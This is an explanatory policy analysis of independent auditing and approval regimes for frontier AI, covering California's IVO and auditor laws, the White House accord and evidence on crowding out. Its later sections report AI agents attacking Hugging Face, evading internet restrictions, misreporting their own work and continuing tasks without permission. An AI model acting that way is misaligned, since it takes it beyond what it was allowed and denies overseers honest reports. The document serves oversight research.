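1. The government sets the outcomes that AI companies must achieve, such as a maximum rate for some type of harm, but doesn't prescribe how.
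2. It licenses private regulators, which design their own rules and tests for achieving those outcomes.
3. Every company the law covers must buy the services of one of these regulators, and can choose which.
4. The government monitors the results and takes away the licence of any private regulator whose clients fall short.

The idea is that private regulators can hire specialists at market salaries and update their methods faster than a legislature can. They would compete to find cheaper or better ways to achieve the outcomes, and the government would only have to judge whether they had succeeded.

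Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, wants a similar system that uses independent verification organizations (IVOs). By Scholl's account, the government would again set outcomes and license the IVOs, but developers could choose whether to take part. Those that got a certificate would receive partial protection from some lawsuits. Scholl adds that a private regulator in Hadfield and Clark's scheme could punish a client, while an IVO could only withhold the certificate and lose the client's fees. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that IVOs would "insulate the facts" from political decisions, but Scholl replies that the facts about vaccines haven't kept vaccines out of politics.

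Scholl's main objection is that IVOs would meet the government's minimum and then compete on speed and cost. Competition improves quality when buyers want it, and a home buyer wants the house to meet the fire code. But a company that buys access to an AI model may be glad to have a lenient IVO, because much of the possible harm would fall on strangers. Scholl also doubts that IVOs would fear losing their licences. The rating agencies' mistakes took years to come to light, and governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few are left. He notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of only $745,000.

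How much an IVO fears losing its licence depends partly on how many clients it has. Suppose it has n clients, each worth the same, and one of them deserves to fail. If the IVO reports honestly, it loses that client. If it grants a false pass, it keeps the client, but there is a probability q that the government finds out and revokes the licence, which costs it all n clients. The false pass is worth more than honesty only if

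q < 1/n

With five clients, a 20% chance of discovery is enough to remove the temptation. With one client, lying pays unless discovery is certain.

An IVO with many clients therefore has better reasons to be honest. But this calculation leaves out delay, and a penalty ten years away deters less than one next month. There are also only about five frontier developers, so an IVO with all five as clients would have the whole market, and the government might not dare to close it. Duflo and colleagues observe that auditors guard their reputations better in concentrated markets, but that American experience suggests this isn't enough without supervision.

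Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient IVO. Scholl thinks it would also destroy the competition that is supposed to improve the tests. The Gujarat trial suggests otherwise, since its auditors couldn't compete for clients but could still earn more by being accurate. A government could similarly assign more work to the IVOs that found the most planted flaws. Assignments might need to last several years, because evaluators take time to learn how a developer works. Scholl's objection is strong when developers choose and pay their own IVO, but much weaker when somebody else chooses the IVO and checks its results.

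### What California and the White House have adopted

The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of Senate Bill 813, California's law on IVOs. The original version offered developers some protection in court for certified models, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*, and a version from January 2026 would have created a state commission on AI safety. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September includes neither provision.

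The bill text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide who can become an independent verification organization (IVO) and when to remove one. An IVO can take payment from the company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

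Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 the same day. It creates a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, after which anyone selling audits of compliance with state AI law must register. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't check their own work or have a financial interest that would compromise them, apart from a reasonable fee. Their reports must list what they didn't examine and where they lacked access, information that would have been useful in the PIP case. People can report misconduct to the state, which can remove an auditor from the registry.

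An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit, so an evaluator could join the company within days of finishing.

The two laws closely resemble Gujarat's system before the trial. They set qualifications, forbid obvious conflicts of interest and allow dishonest auditors to be removed, but the company still chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's work. Although fees can't depend on the result, a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different auditor the next year.

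The state's expert group recommends in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, that California license IVOs and consider assigning evaluations to them itself, CalMatters reports. Hadfield was one of the four outside experts, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Testing would become mandatory during training, development and deployment, and the state would set the baseline standards. IVOs would have to give regulators their unredacted findings, UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports. Developers would still pay the auditors' fees, plus a surcharge to fund a public computing service. None of this is binding without new legislation, which governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to pursue quickly when he takes office in January 2027, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's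 AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

The federal government has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Infosecurity Magazine describes:

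1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls too.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that the company acts on them.

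The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". Mondaq points out that the accord doesn't define independence, set qualifications for auditors, prescribe methods or specify who selects the auditor. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that this could raise antitrust concerns.

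On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also agreed to set minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have the board committee meet by then. An auditor could therefore start work a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

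A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would go further by making large frontier developers hire IVOs to audit them twice a year, according to Samp, Tobey and colleagues (2026) in *US Federal*. The director of CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would license the IVOs and receive their reports. IVOs could refer violations to prosecutors, and would have to do so if a catastrophe seemed imminent. These provisions would expire after three years.

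| | Who chooses the certifier | Who pays | Who checks the certifier | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | The regulator, but rarely | The plant and the regulator |
| Gujarat, trial | Researchers, at random | A central fund | Engineering colleges, which repeat a fifth of the readings | The plant and the regulator |
| California's September laws | The developer | The developer | A state agency, mainly after complaints | The developer |
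| California's November proposals | The developer, or possibly the state | The developer | The state, which can revoke a licence | State regulators, without redactions |
| White House Accord | Not specified | Not specified | Nobody named | A committee of the developer's board |
| Draft federal bill | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Presumably the developer | The director of CAISI | The director of CAISI |

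None of the AI schemes includes central payment, and none clearly includes back-checks. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed central payment and that Anthropic has endorsed it.

### Whether evaluators may publish without permission

Even an honest evaluator may be unable to tell the public what it found. Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and neither that law nor the White House Accord requires publication. The public may hear only the company's summary, and the company can withhold a bad result.

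More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September 2026 asking developers to use evaluators who keep full editorial control. They also want each developer to give several evaluation groups the same access as its own safety staff. A developer would find it harder to hide an unwelcome finding if several groups were examining the same model. Siegel-Singh adds that evaluators who share their results let others judge the quality of their work.

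The companies don't reject this in principle. A column in the Financial Express says that Amodei has argued for letting evaluators publish key findings without the company's editorial control, and that OpenAI has called for editorial independence. It is harder to settle who decides which details are too dangerous to publish. A working method for getting past Tern's safeguards would help criminals, so Saltmarsh would have a good reason to keep it secret, but it might give the same reason for hiding something that was merely embarrassing.

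The column suggests a sensible procedure in which the company could correct errors, supply more evidence and point out dangerous details, but an independent reviewer with security expertise would decide what to remove. The published version would still give the evaluator's conclusion, explain the redactions and record any serious disagreement. SB 813 has a small version of this, requiring an IVO that redacts its yearly report to the state to describe what it left out and why. But that report covers the IVO's own methods and funding, not its findings about any model.

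Publication may matter less if the findings go to someone with the power to act on them. Gujarat's auditors reported to the plant and the regulator, and the worst polluters cleaned up because they feared the regulator. California's November proposals and the draft federal bill would send findings to a government office. The case for letting evaluators publish is strongest under the accord, where the only guaranteed recipient is a committee of the company's own board.

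The right to publish also doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will be hired again. If its findings embarrass Saltmarsh this year, Saltmarsh may hire someone else next year. Editorial control therefore works best when the developer doesn't choose the evaluator.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a compulsory audit law for AI hiring tools, Local Law 144. It covers software that scores or ranks job candidates and substantially assists or replaces human judgement. An employer can't use such a tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. Either the employer or the software's vendor can choose and pay the auditor, but the auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in either company.

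The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, then divides each rate by the highest rate. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool. The law also doesn't require the auditor to check for discrimination by age or disability, or to check whether the tool picks good workers.

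For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some don't use such software, and others may have decided that a person still makes the real decision, which would put their tool outside the law. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that are breaking the law, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

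Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have stopped using them or decided the law didn't apply. The auditors may also have been lenient, but nobody has repeated their calculations the way Gujarat's back-checkers repeated pollution readings.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had received only two complaints in two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

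Frontier developers would have less room to decide that a law doesn't apply to them, because there are few of them and most proposals define them by computing power, revenue or test scores. New York's experience is a closer guide to how the thousands of businesses that build products on models like Tern might respond. It is also relevant to California's registry, which will rely heavily on reports of misconduct. Job applicants rarely know when a hiring tool has treated them unfairly, and the public is even less likely to know when an evaluator has skipped a test.

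### Government testers

A government laboratory doesn't need developers as customers, so it avoids the conflict of interest in the private schemes. It can also see classified information about threats, which most private evaluators can't. The industry-funded standards body that Hassabis proposes, with federal oversight, would fall between the two.

Finding enough capable people is difficult. The draft federal bill implies a budget of about $100 million a year for CAISI, and developers can usually pay specialists far more than a government can. Gujarat turned to private auditors because state inspections weren't enforcing the pollution limits, and its regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

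A public authority that lacks staff may also hand the work back to the industry, which leaves a conflict of interest even though the government issues the approval. The Federal Aviation Administration, Amodei's preferred model for regulating AI, has long authorised Boeing employees to carry out some certification tasks on its behalf. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, a committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that some of these employees had failed to pass important safety information to the agency.

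Government testers also answer to politicians. Under the draft bill, the Commerce Secretary would appoint CAISI's director. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the Trump administration was long suspicious of the private groups best able to test frontier models, because many of them have ties to effective altruism. Supporters of that movement try to calculate how to do the most good, and many favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience".

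An administration with that attitude could close a government laboratory or tell it what to conclude, and a later one could use the laboratory to punish a company it disliked. Licensing private IVOs doesn't remove the danger, because whoever grants the licences can refuse them to evaluators whose politics they dislike. A director with a fixed term, written reasons for each decision and a right of appeal would all help.

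But the government doesn't have to do all of the testing. In Gujarat, private auditors took most of the measurements, and public money paid for rechecking a fifth of them. CAISI could do something similar by repeating a random sample of an IVO's tests and occasionally planting a flaw. This would take far fewer people than testing every model from scratch, though they would have to be at least as good as the evaluators they were checking.

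## Whether outside rules weaken a developer's own safety work

Even a good certifier sees only part of a developer's safety work. The developer decides how to train a model, how many people to assign to security, and whether to look into something odd that no required test covers. Much of this work is voluntary, and an outside rule could displace it or lead companies to do more.

### How a required minimum can lower effort

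Suppose that Saltmarsh, the fictional developer of Tern, runs 50 kinds of safety test because its safety staff think all 50 are useful. A new rule then requires its models to pass 20 of them. Even if everyone acts in good faith, managers now know which 20 can hold up a launch, so the staff get computing time for those and have to argue for the other 30. Saltmarsh may also, still in good faith, start training its models to do well on the 20, which makes the scores less informative.

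The rule may also remove a commercial reason for doing more than it requires. Saltmarsh used to tell hospitals that it tested more thoroughly than its rivals, but once every model on sale has the same certificate, a hospital's purchasing department may stop asking about testing. A Saltmarsh engineer with a vague worry about Tern may not report it, assuming the certifier will catch any real problem, and the certifier may assume that Saltmarsh's engineers would have mentioned it.

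Compliance takes up staff time too. If Saltmarsh employs four experts on biological weapons, they will probably end up writing the required documents on that subject. Companies can have this problem even with rules they wrote themselves. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the lead author of the latest major revision of Anthropic's safety framework, argues that some of the old requirements were "distorting our safety efforts". Anthropic could at least rewrite those requirements, which a company can't do with a law.

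Liability also gives companies a reason to prevent harm, including harm that no rule covers. *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell, shows that it can be best to combine the threat of lawsuits with a required minimum level of safety. Lawsuits alone deter too little when a company can't afford to pay for all the harm it does, or when victims may never sue. A regulator doesn't know how dangerous each company's activities are, so it sets the same minimum for everyone, which is too low for the most dangerous companies. With both in place, the regulator can set a moderate minimum, and the threat of lawsuits leads the most dangerous companies to exceed it.

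A safe harbour, which protects certified companies from some lawsuits, removes that incentive. Suppose an extra safeguard would cost Saltmarsh $2 million and make a $1 billion accident one percentage point less likely, preventing $10 million of expected harm. Even if Saltmarsh has only a 50% chance of having to pay after an accident, the safeguard saves it $5 million in expected damages, so it is worth buying. If a certificate protects Saltmarsh from having to pay, the safeguard saves it no damages, though it may still protect the company's reputation.

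Now suppose the accident would do $1 trillion of harm, Saltmarsh is worth $10 billion, and the safeguard costs $200 million. By cutting the chance of the accident by one percentage point, the safeguard would prevent $10 billion of expected harm. But Saltmarsh can't lose more than it has, so the safeguard saves it at most $100 million, and it has no financial reason to buy it, with or without a safe harbour. A safe harbour therefore weakens the incentive for safety most when the company could pay for the harm. For catastrophes, the threat of lawsuits is too weak even without one, which is an argument for an outside rule.

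California dropped its planned safe harbour for certified developers, and Amodei opposes having one. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him as writing in November 2026 that simply complying with AI legislation shouldn't shield companies from liability. Amodei also rejects the view that liability alone is enough.

### How a veto can raise effort

Carpenter and Ezell argue that a regulator's veto makes companies test more. They base this argument on mathematical models by Carpenter and Ting (2007) and Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in which a company pays for experiments and a regulator decides whether the results are good enough.

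Suppose a developer, Saltmarsh, thinks there is a one-in-five chance that its model, Tern, is dangerous. Each round of testing would expose a dangerous model half the time. After one clean round, the chance that Tern is dangerous falls to 11%. After two it is 6%, after three 3%, and after four 1.5%. If Saltmarsh would release Tern at any risk below 10%, it will stop after two rounds. If the approval authority requires a risk below 2%, Saltmarsh has to run four.

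This assumes each round looks for something new, since repeating the same tests would add little. It also assumes the authority is stricter than the company. If Saltmarsh already wanted the chance to be below 1%, the rule wouldn't make it test more. If testing costs more than Tern is likely to earn, Saltmarsh may abandon Tern, which would be a loss if the model was safe.

Companies also have to think about their next product. Carpenter and Ezell point out that drug companies make much of their money from their newest drugs, so even a profitable company wants the regulator to think well of it. A good reputation can make approval more likely and faster. This should matter even more to AI developers, which may release several models a year. But concern for reputation could also discourage a company from looking for problems in its own models. If Saltmarsh has to hand over every test result,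 its managers may avoid exploratory tests that could produce embarrassing ones. A regulator could reduce this risk by being more lenient about problems a company finds and reports itself than about those somebody else finds.

A rule that covers every developer also stops rivals from gaining an advantage by doing less safety work. Anthropic (2025) made this argument when it endorsed SB 53, California's disclosure law, saying that without it, developers could face growing incentives to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Anthropic had an interest in supporting a law that mostly required what it was already doing, but that doesn't make its argument wrong, since the argument is about whether companies like Anthropic can keep doing it under competitive pressure.

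A rule can also help safety staff win arguments inside a company. The best evidence from AI comes from a rule that a developer imposed on itself. From 2023, Anthropic's framework required stricter safeguards before the launch of models with certain dangerous abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports that this requirement led it to build stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are filters that block requests and answers connected with chemical or biological weapons. It put them into service in May 2025. This is the company's own assessment, and it might have built the filters anyway. Still, it seems plausible that engineers work faster on a safeguard when the launch depends on it. An outside veto should give safety staff more authority than an internal rule because management can't waive it.

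### Three developers and a minimum of six

The benefit of a minimum safety standard depends partly on which developers change their behaviour. Suppose three developers have safety levels of 3, 5 and 9, and a new rule requires at least 6. The first two have to improve, and if the third stays at 9, no developer becomes less safe. But if crowding out is as bad as critics fear and all three settle at 6, the average rises only from 5.7 to 6. The weakest developer's level doubles, while the best developer's falls by a third.

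Whether this is a gain depends on how harm varies with the safety level. Suppose a model at level 9 causes 1 unit of harm for a given amount of use, and each level lower doubles the harm. Models at levels 3, 5 and 9 then cause 64, 16 and 1 units, and a model at level 6 causes 8.

| Where the harm comes from | Harm before the rule | Harm if all settle at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, who choose the least protected model | 64 | 8 |
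| Ordinary use, split equally among the three | 27 | 8 |
| Ordinary use, with 90% going to the safest developer and 5% to each of the others | 4.9 | 8 |
| An ability that only the safest developer's model has | 1 | 8 |

If criminals can use any of the three models to plan an attack, the least safe one matters most, and the rule cuts harm by seven-eighths even though the safest developer has become careless. If only the safest developer's model is capable enough to be dangerous, the same rule multiplies harm by eight. For everyday mistakes, the effect depends on market share. The safest developer would need a very large share before its decline outweighed the improvement elsewhere. With 70% of use going to it, 20% to the middle developer and 10% to the least safe, harm would still fall from 10.3 to 8.

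The doubling is an assumption, and a smaller multiple would make the rule look worse. The table also leaves out new safety methods. If the developer at level 9 finds better ways to protect models and the others copy them, its decline will eventually harm everyone. That seems a serious concern because nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models reliably safe.

Frontier AI probably poses some harms of each kind. A criminal who wants help with a common type of cyberattack can try one model after another. But the ability to find flaws in well-defended software appears first in one or two leading models, and the ability to escape human control might too. For those dangers, a regulator should worry a good deal about making the leading developers complacent.

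### Fines, factories and inspections

The most famous experiment on crowding out, reported in Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini's *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), followed ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents were late. The researchers counted late parents for four weeks, and then six of the centres began charging 10 shekels (less than $3 at the time) to parents who were more than ten minutes late. The other four changed nothing. In the centres with the fine, the number of late parents roughly doubled over the following weeks. When those centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, lateness didn't return to its old level in the remaining month of the study.

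The usual explanation is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. If so, a small penalty can be worse than none, and repealing it may not undo the damage. But this was a small study of parents, not companies, and the fine was low enough to be worth paying. A fine under SB 53 might be similar, though a ban on releasing a model would not. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers face up to $1 million for each violation of their own published framework, which a company with billions of dollars in revenue could treat as a price.

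A closer parallel for companies is Responsible Care, a programme that the American chemical industry's trade association launched after the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt codes of good practice, but in the early years no outsider checked whether they did, and members that fell short faced no real penalty. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) used federal data on toxic releases from 1987 to 1996 and found that, after the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. A later study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that members' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants.

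The same two researchers also studied accidents, which the programme seems to have made less likely by more than two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant, while much of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. AI developers under a similarly weak scheme might work harder to prevent failures that would embarrass them than to prevent harm to strangers. This is a guess from two results, neither from a randomised trial. Responsible Care is also poor evidence against an approval regime, since nobody could veto anything. It is much more like the White House Accord, which consists of voluntary promises with no stated penalties.

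Jodi Short and Michael Toffel (2010) studied records from 1993 to 2003 on American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act, some of which had committed to look for their own violations and report them. Sites that had made this commitment were more likely to follow through if inspectors kept a close watch on them and their competitors, which is the opposite of simple crowding out. But sites that had committed under an explicit threat of punishment were less likely to follow through than those that had volunteered. Sites with poor records were also less likely to follow through.

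The sites in that study chose whether to make the promise, so they may have differed from other sites in ways the researchers couldn't see. David Levine, Toffel and Matthew Johnson (2012) avoided much of this problem because California's workplace safety agency had randomly picked some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the agency could have picked but didn't. Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no sign that inspections led to lower sales, fewer jobs or more business failures.

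This is the strongest evidence here that outside checks can improve safety. The study counted injuries, not compliance, so if inspected employers had cut back a lot on voluntary precautions, the harm should have shown up in the results. But 9.4% is an average and could reflect a large improvement at careless workplaces and a small decline at careful ones, which is what critics fear for AI. In the Gujarat trial of pollution auditors, nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters. Factory inspectors also know which hazards to look for, such as a missing guard rail, but evaluators of frontier models often don't.

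### Boeing employees who signed off for the regulator

The history of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a developer's own safety staff can lose influence inside an approval system. Some Boeing employees checked parts of the company's work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), so they had loyalties to both their employer and the government.

According to the final report of the House Transportation Committee (2020), software known as MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, and it relied on a single sensor at a time. In a simulator in 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Some of the employees authorised to act for the FAA knew of this, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In October 2018 and March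 2019, faulty sensor readings set off MCAS on two flights, and both planes crashed.

The certification process affected how Boeing described its MCAS software. According to the committee, staff at a 2013 meeting discussed presenting MCAS outside the company as an addition to an older system, because a new function could mean more certification work and pilot training. Authorised employees might have objected, but in an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of those who responded said they had encountered undue pressure, and 29% were worried about what would happen if they reported it.

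After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing and the FAA both maintained that the plane had complied with the rules. That may have been true, and it illustrates how a company can come to aim for passing certification instead of safety. But the case doesn't show that Boeing would have been more careful without certification. Flying became far safer over the decades in which the FAA certified airliners, though many other things improved too. The more specific problem was that Boeing controlled the careers of the people who signed off on its planes for the government. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each person chosen for this work and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them.

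An AI authority with a small staff would be tempted to delegate in the same way, by letting Saltmarsh's red team certify Tern. It would at least need to protect the team's members from dismissal and let them contact the authority without going through a manager. In his November essay, Amodei suggests roughly the reverse, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. The blogger thezvi welcomes the idea but complains that evaluators haven't received everything an employee would, partly because developers want to protect their intellectual property.

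### What developers did to their own frameworks

Developers' record on voluntary safety work in 2025 and 2026 is mixed, although critics of approval often assume that developers will keep this work up if governments leave them alone.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first published safety frameworks to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one. Four more joined later, and twelve had published by the time METR counted. Stelling and colleagues, who work for the non-profit SaferAI, graded those twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken largely from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. These grades cover the written frameworks, not the companies' actual practices. Stelling and colleagues also found that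 some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without clearly explaining why.

Some frameworks let a developer relax its requirements if its rivals have weaker safeguards. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set conditions, including that it would publicly acknowledge the change and that the change mustn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If companies measure risk relative to their competitors, each could truthfully say that it was no worse than the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that this approach could let standards fall across the whole industry.

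Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its framework's requirement to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. The company attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

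The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on leading models. Anthropic therefore separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It promises to follow some of the industry-wide recommendations only when it is confident that other relevant developers are following them too.

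GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* found that Anthropic hadn't lowered any safeguard already in place. Anthropic also promised to match a rival's safeguard if it works better and costs about the same, so competitors can raise its standards as well as lower them. The revision's lead author maintains that the framework had always let Anthropic drop commitments that other developers didn't share, but accepts that the company gave people a different impression. Many outsiders nevertheless concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

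Anthropic had other reasons besides competition. The company had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a dangerous threshold, but they often didn't. Its models passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Any company would also need government help to achieve some of the strictest security measures.

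Anthropic, which supported regulation, gave up a demanding promise and cited the lack of regulation as one reason. Whatever its mix of motives, no approval rule caused the change. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming its rivals, but its explanation fits the argument that careful developers need rules to protect them from less careful ones. It also weakens the idea that voluntary effort is stable and that an outside rule would disturb it.

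Fining developers for breaking their own safety commitments gives them a reason to write commitments that are hard to violate. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, by the watchdog The Midas Project, argues that companies tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. Its example is GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026 and rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project says this rating should have triggered safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against its users' wishes. OpenAI has replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. Under SB 53, such a disagreement could lead to a fine. Companies evidently favored vague wording even before the law took effect, since an earlier study by Stelling and colleagues found many phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate".

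Anthropic addresses its legal duties in separate documents and keeps its own framework for the risks it considers most important. The blogger thezvi complains that the company makes one submission for the law and another "for real". This duplication could mean wasted paperwork, but it also suggests that SB 53 hasn't replaced Anthropic's own policy, which would be some evidence that outside rules don't crowd out a developer's own safety work.

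### Laws that copied what companies already did

The American laws passed so far provide little evidence on whether outside rules crowd out developers' own safety work, because they require little that is new. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared six state bills with European rules and voluntary commitments. It found that modest bills, which mirrored existing industry practice, had become law, while the most demanding ones had failed. Most leading developers, for instance, already published the kind of safety framework that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require.

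Legislators removed the provisions that would have required more change. Drafts of both laws required developers to hire an outside evaluator, but the final texts did not. An early version of the RAISE Act would also have barred developers from releasing models that posed too great a risk, and legislators removed that as well. Illinois kept a requirement to use outside evaluators. CSIS suggests that the final version of SB 53 became a benchmark, after which other states moved quickly towards the same light requirements. If so, legislators as well as companies can come to treat a minimum as a target.

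These laws could still help by making a careless developer publish something and by stopping companies from abandoning what they do now. On the scale used for the three developers, though, legislators have set the minimum at around 3 or 4, so we can't learn from these laws what the company at 9 would do under a minimum of 6.

### Delays that no law required

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic several times held back models or training that no law told them to hold back.

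After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and delayed parts of the development and release of Astra, its next major model. Astra was the first model to reach the "critical" level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's own framework, which requires stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic later paused some training for several weeks after two incidents of its own, one of them during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute.

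In late September, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models again, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and used a public chatbot. A few days later, the company cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was more capable than its predecessors but less honest about what it had done, and more likely to continue a task without asking permission. As part of its work on the year's agent incidents, OpenAI also introduced a monitoring system meant to catch misbehaviour more quickly.

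Anthropic's decision in November is harder to explain as a response to an accident. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, and that Amodei said no incident had prompted this. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that it has also paused the general release of new frontier models and is moving technical staff to safety and security work during the delay.

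These decisions show that at least two leading developers will sometimes do more than the law requires, to their own disadvantage, so there is voluntary effort that a rule could crowd out. A rule limited to catastrophic risks, like the one Anthropic has proposed, might well have allowed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that overstates its own work isn't necessarily a catastrophe. It is unclear whether OpenAI would still have cancelled the release if the model had officially passed. Its safety staff could have made the same case, but colleagues who wanted to launch could have pointed to the pass.

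However, the companies were also under outside pressure. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had signed a letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier AI if necessary, and both companies had endorsed it. OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra the day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI. Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public during the summer, and each had reason to appear the more responsible of the two. Some of this restraint may have come from the prospect of regulation, and if so, it could fade if regulation became less likely.

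Voluntary delays are also unpredictable. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions. CSIS notes that Anthropic's decision in April to hold back Mythos from general release was in line with the Seoul commitments, but that no authority could have compelled it and another company might have decided differently. In terms of the three-developer example, the companies that delayed may be the ones at level 9, and their delays do not constrain a competitor at level 3.

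None of this isolates the effect of an approval rule, because the developers weren't working under one when they made these decisions. Changes in frameworks, laws and delays also coincided with a series of accidents, rapid technical progress and a fight over regulation. The randomised evidence from workplaces makes it unlikely that outside checks reduce safety on average, but it doesn't show how they affect the most careful company.

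### Leaving a reason to exceed the minimum

A legislator who worries about the company at level 9 can address that concern and still set a minimum standard. The simplest step is to keep liability in place, so that a certified company still has a reason to prevent harms it could be made to pay for. Publishing detailed results would also help, because a careful developer could then show customers that it had passed comfortably.

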